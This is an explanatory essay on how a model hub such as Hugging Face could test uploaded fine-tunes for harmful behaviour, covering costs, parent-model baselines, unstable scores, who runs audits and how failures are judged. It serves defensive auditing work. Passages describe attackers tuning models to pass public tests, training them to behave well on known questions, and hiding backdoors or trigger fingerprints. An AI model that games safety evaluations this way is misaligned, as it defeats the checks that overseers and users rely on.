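Kahana and colleagues ran one of the largest published tests of models from Hugging Face. They gave 2,026 fine-tunes and adapters 2,500 questions each on general knowledge, reasoning, programming and mathematics. They ran each model with and without its system prompt, producing roughly 10 million answers in total. Some obscure models were excellent. One rarely downloaded derivative of Llama 3.1 8B raised the score on maths problems from 83.2 to 96.0 per cent.

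The researchers considered it computationally infeasible to test every upload this way. That is reasonable for a university group, but too pessimistic for a large hub. Asking 3.27 million models 2,500 questions each would produce about 8 billion answers. At the speed assumed earlier, generating them would take around 45,000 GPU-hours, less than loading the models would take.

Kahana and colleagues also reduced the number of questions needed. They gave every model a short first test, kept the best 100 in each family, and used the remaining questions on those. With an average of 50 questions per model, the method usually found one of the best three or four. It worked because a few questions are enough to identify weak models. A hub using this method to look for harmful models would have to clear most uploads after the short test, and it would almost certainly clear a model with one altered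 dose.

Safety audits have been much smaller. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared nine models on two sets of harmful prompts. On the AILuminate set, commercial models gave unsafe answers to between 2.5 and 4.3 per cent of prompts, Qwen2.5 and Llama chat models to between 10.8 and 21.8 per cent, and two small reasoning models to about 55 per cent. These differences make it hard to choose one pass mark for a whole hub. A limit of 10 per cent would reject widely used models from Alibaba and Meta, while one of 25 per cent would accept a derivative that had become twice as unsafe as its parent.

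Comparing each upload with its parent avoids this problem. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal behaviour varied less within official model families than between them, so a parent's score is a sensible baseline. A derivative that scores very differently has probably changed in an important way.

But legitimate fine-tuning often causes that kind of change. In *SafeTune* (2026), a clinical fine-tune reduced a model's refusals from 87.0 to 57.5 per cent. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several medical models with their parents and found no significant safety benefit overall. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its parent, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. The study attributes such losses to training that rewards a model for answering medical questions, which can make it less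 likely to refuse. An automatic limit based on the parent's score might therefore reject Heron-Clinic before anyone tampered with it.

The scores are also unstable. By chance alone, a model that gives unsafe answers 10 per cent of the time can score anywhere from about 8 to 12 per cent on a test of 1,000 prompts, and from about 2 to 18 per cent on a test of 50. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measured 150 versions of two models and found that models trained on the same data with the same settings received different harm scores when only the random seed changed. The scores also depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is.

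*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found automated safety judgements unreliable when fine-tuned models wrote incoherent text, and badly made uploads would produce plenty of it. A hub would also need a rule for missing answers, because counting them as safe could improve a model's score when it fails to finish. For one model in the nine-model audit, doing so would have lowered the unsafe rate to 11.7 per cent.

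Researchers also tend to choose models that are easy to study. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes selecting models for an audit of safety loss by starting with small models that had many derivatives, reading the model cards, and picking a varied set of fine-tunes for each parent. It acknowledges that this favours well-documented models. An undocumented re-upload with a misleading name would be unlikely to be selected this way.

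No published audit appears to have tested a random sample of the whole hub for harmful behaviour. Testing 3,000 models at 62 cents each would cost only about $1,900. If none of them failed, the researchers could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one model in 1,000 had the kinds of behaviour the test could detect. The audit wouldn't cover well-hidden backdoors, but it would give hubs a better figure than the one in 10,000 assumed here.

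### Testing popular models first

Most people download the same few models, so a hub could protect many users by testing only those. In Hugging Face's summer report, about 44,000 repositories accounted for 99.2 per cent of downloads. Testing them would take about 3,700 GPU-hours and cost about $27,000, including the judge. The hub could then afford to run thousands of carefully chosen prompts on each model and have a person read the worrying answers.

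Downloads are concentrated even among popular models. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* examined the 3,000 most-downloaded models on 9 July 2026. The top 100 had 53.4 per cent of the group's downloads, and the top 500 had 79.1 per cent. These shares are hard to reconcile with Kahana and colleagues' claim that 0.0015 per cent of models, or about 30, account for 95 per cent of all downloads.

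Estimates of how concentrated downloads are also conflict. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) collected the 200 most-downloaded models for each of 265 weeks, a total of 2,875 different models that accounted for 49.6 per cent of all downloads. Hugging Face's spring report (2026) attributed the same share to only 200 models, so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong. The difference matters little for testing, since all 2,875 could be tested in about 240 GPU-hours.

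The most-downloaded model in Friedman's snapshot, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 255.4 million downloads. It is an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that software can find similar texts. It doesn't answer questions, so asking it for a dangerous recipe would reveal nothing. To test it, the hub might check whether particular words make a search engine that uses it rank the wrong documents first. Small models like this one, with fewer than a billion weights, received 83 per cent of downloads, according to news.baeke.info's *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026).

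Lambert and Brand note that automated downloads inflate the counts of small models especially, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of customers counts as only one download. They still found that downloads tracked other measures of use quite closely, so the ranking is a reasonable starting point.

A list of popular models also changes too slowly to catch a new attack. news.baeke.info reports that none of the 25 most-downloaded models came from 2026. theCUBE Research found only one model in both the top 25 by downloads and the top 25 by likes. A hub would therefore have to test trending models separately. The fake privacy filter reached the top of the trending list in less than a day, so testing would need to begin within hours.

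The hub could also test each model when it reaches 200 downloads. Around 14 per cent of models, or about 470,000, have passed that mark, and testing them would cost roughly $290,000. An attacker could still reach users through up to 200 downloads before the model was tested, and someone who wanted to harm one hospital would need only one download.

A hub could also use family trees to choose which uploads to test. *LLM DNA* (2025) proposes a tree based on how models behave, and suggests that when auditors find a parent unsafe, they should check its descendants first. This would be especially useful for compressed copies. Three accounts made 52 per cent of the 8,164 copies in the 10a Labs study. The hub could test an original thoroughly, then ask each copy fewer questions to see whether it gives nearly the same answers.

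Under any of these schemes, a hub would need to repeat the test after a relevant change, such as Mir2k's late replacement of its chat templates. It could ignore edits to the model card and rerun the test only when someone changes the weights, template, settings, tokenizer or code. The hub already receives a hash for each file, so it can detect these changes without reading the whole model.

### Who would run the tests?

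Uploaders could test their own models and publish the results, which would cost the hub almost nothing, but many would probably not bother. Kahana and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of the excellent but obscure models in their study had no documentation of the relevant strengths, even though good scores would have attracted users. A dishonest uploader could also invent the results or test a different file from the one uploaded.

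Random checks would discourage some people from submitting false results. If the hub repeated 5 per cent of the tests, it would probably miss a single false result, but it would have a 92 per cent chance of checking at least one of 50 from the same person. An attacker could open a new account for each upload, so the checks would work best against people who care about their account's reputation.

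Attackers can also run a public test on their own computers and adjust the model until it passes, or train it to behave well on those particular questions. The hub could keep its questions secret and change them regularly, but it would also have to limit repeated attempts. If a harmful model fails 80 per cent of the time because its answers vary by chance, it has an 89 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. Keeping the questions secret would also prevent honest uploaders from seeing exactly why their model failed.

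Outside auditors have less reason than the uploader to hide bad results, and they have found most of the known malicious uploads. They could also bring expertise that a hub lacks, such as a pharmacist's knowledge of drug doses. But they usually choose a small set of models and publish once, as AI Forensics did when it gave nine image editors a single request each. Regular audits would need ongoing funding. If the hub paid for them, it would have to let the auditors publish results that embarrassed it.

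Charging uploaders would put much of the cost on volunteers. According to 10a Labs, one account run by a student had more than 26,000 models, mostly ordinary conversions. Testing them at 62 cents each would have cost about $16,000. The hub, or Nvidia as its future owner, could pay more easily. Companies that already buy private storage and security features from Hugging Face might also pay to test the models they use, but other users would benefit only if the hub published the results.

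### Who would decide what counts as a failure?

Someone also has to decide what to do with borderline results. Some of the false alarms in the study by Egler and colleagues were partly justified. A harmless model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse a harmful request, although its answers weren't very useful or coherent. Another, trained on examples of insecure code written for teaching, didn't become generally malicious, but somebody could have used it to obtain attack code. A reviewer could reasonably pass or fail either model.

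The parent model's developer would know it best, but might also want to get rid of a competing derivative. The hub's staff are more neutral and already decide on reports, but they would need outside help judging medical or chemical answers. Uploaders would need a way to appeal, and should at least be able to see the answers that failed, even if the hub keeps the rest of the test secret.

If the hub blocked every model that failed its test, it would stop some legitimate work. Gaperon-8B has a deliberate backdoor so that researchers can study one safely. Some developers plant a secret trigger as a fingerprint so they can later prove that a copy came from their model. Security teams train models on harmful requests to build better filters, and hospitals want models that discuss overdoses without refusing. All of these models could look dangerous in an automatic test.

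The hub could publish the result on the model's page instead of blocking the upload. For a clinical model like the one in *SafeTune*, the page might show that the parent refused 87.0 per cent of harmful requests and the fine-tune 57.5 per cent. A hospital could then decide whether the difference matters for its purpose. The page would also need to list what the test covered, because a user who sees a good refusal score might otherwise assume that somebody has checked the doses the model gives.
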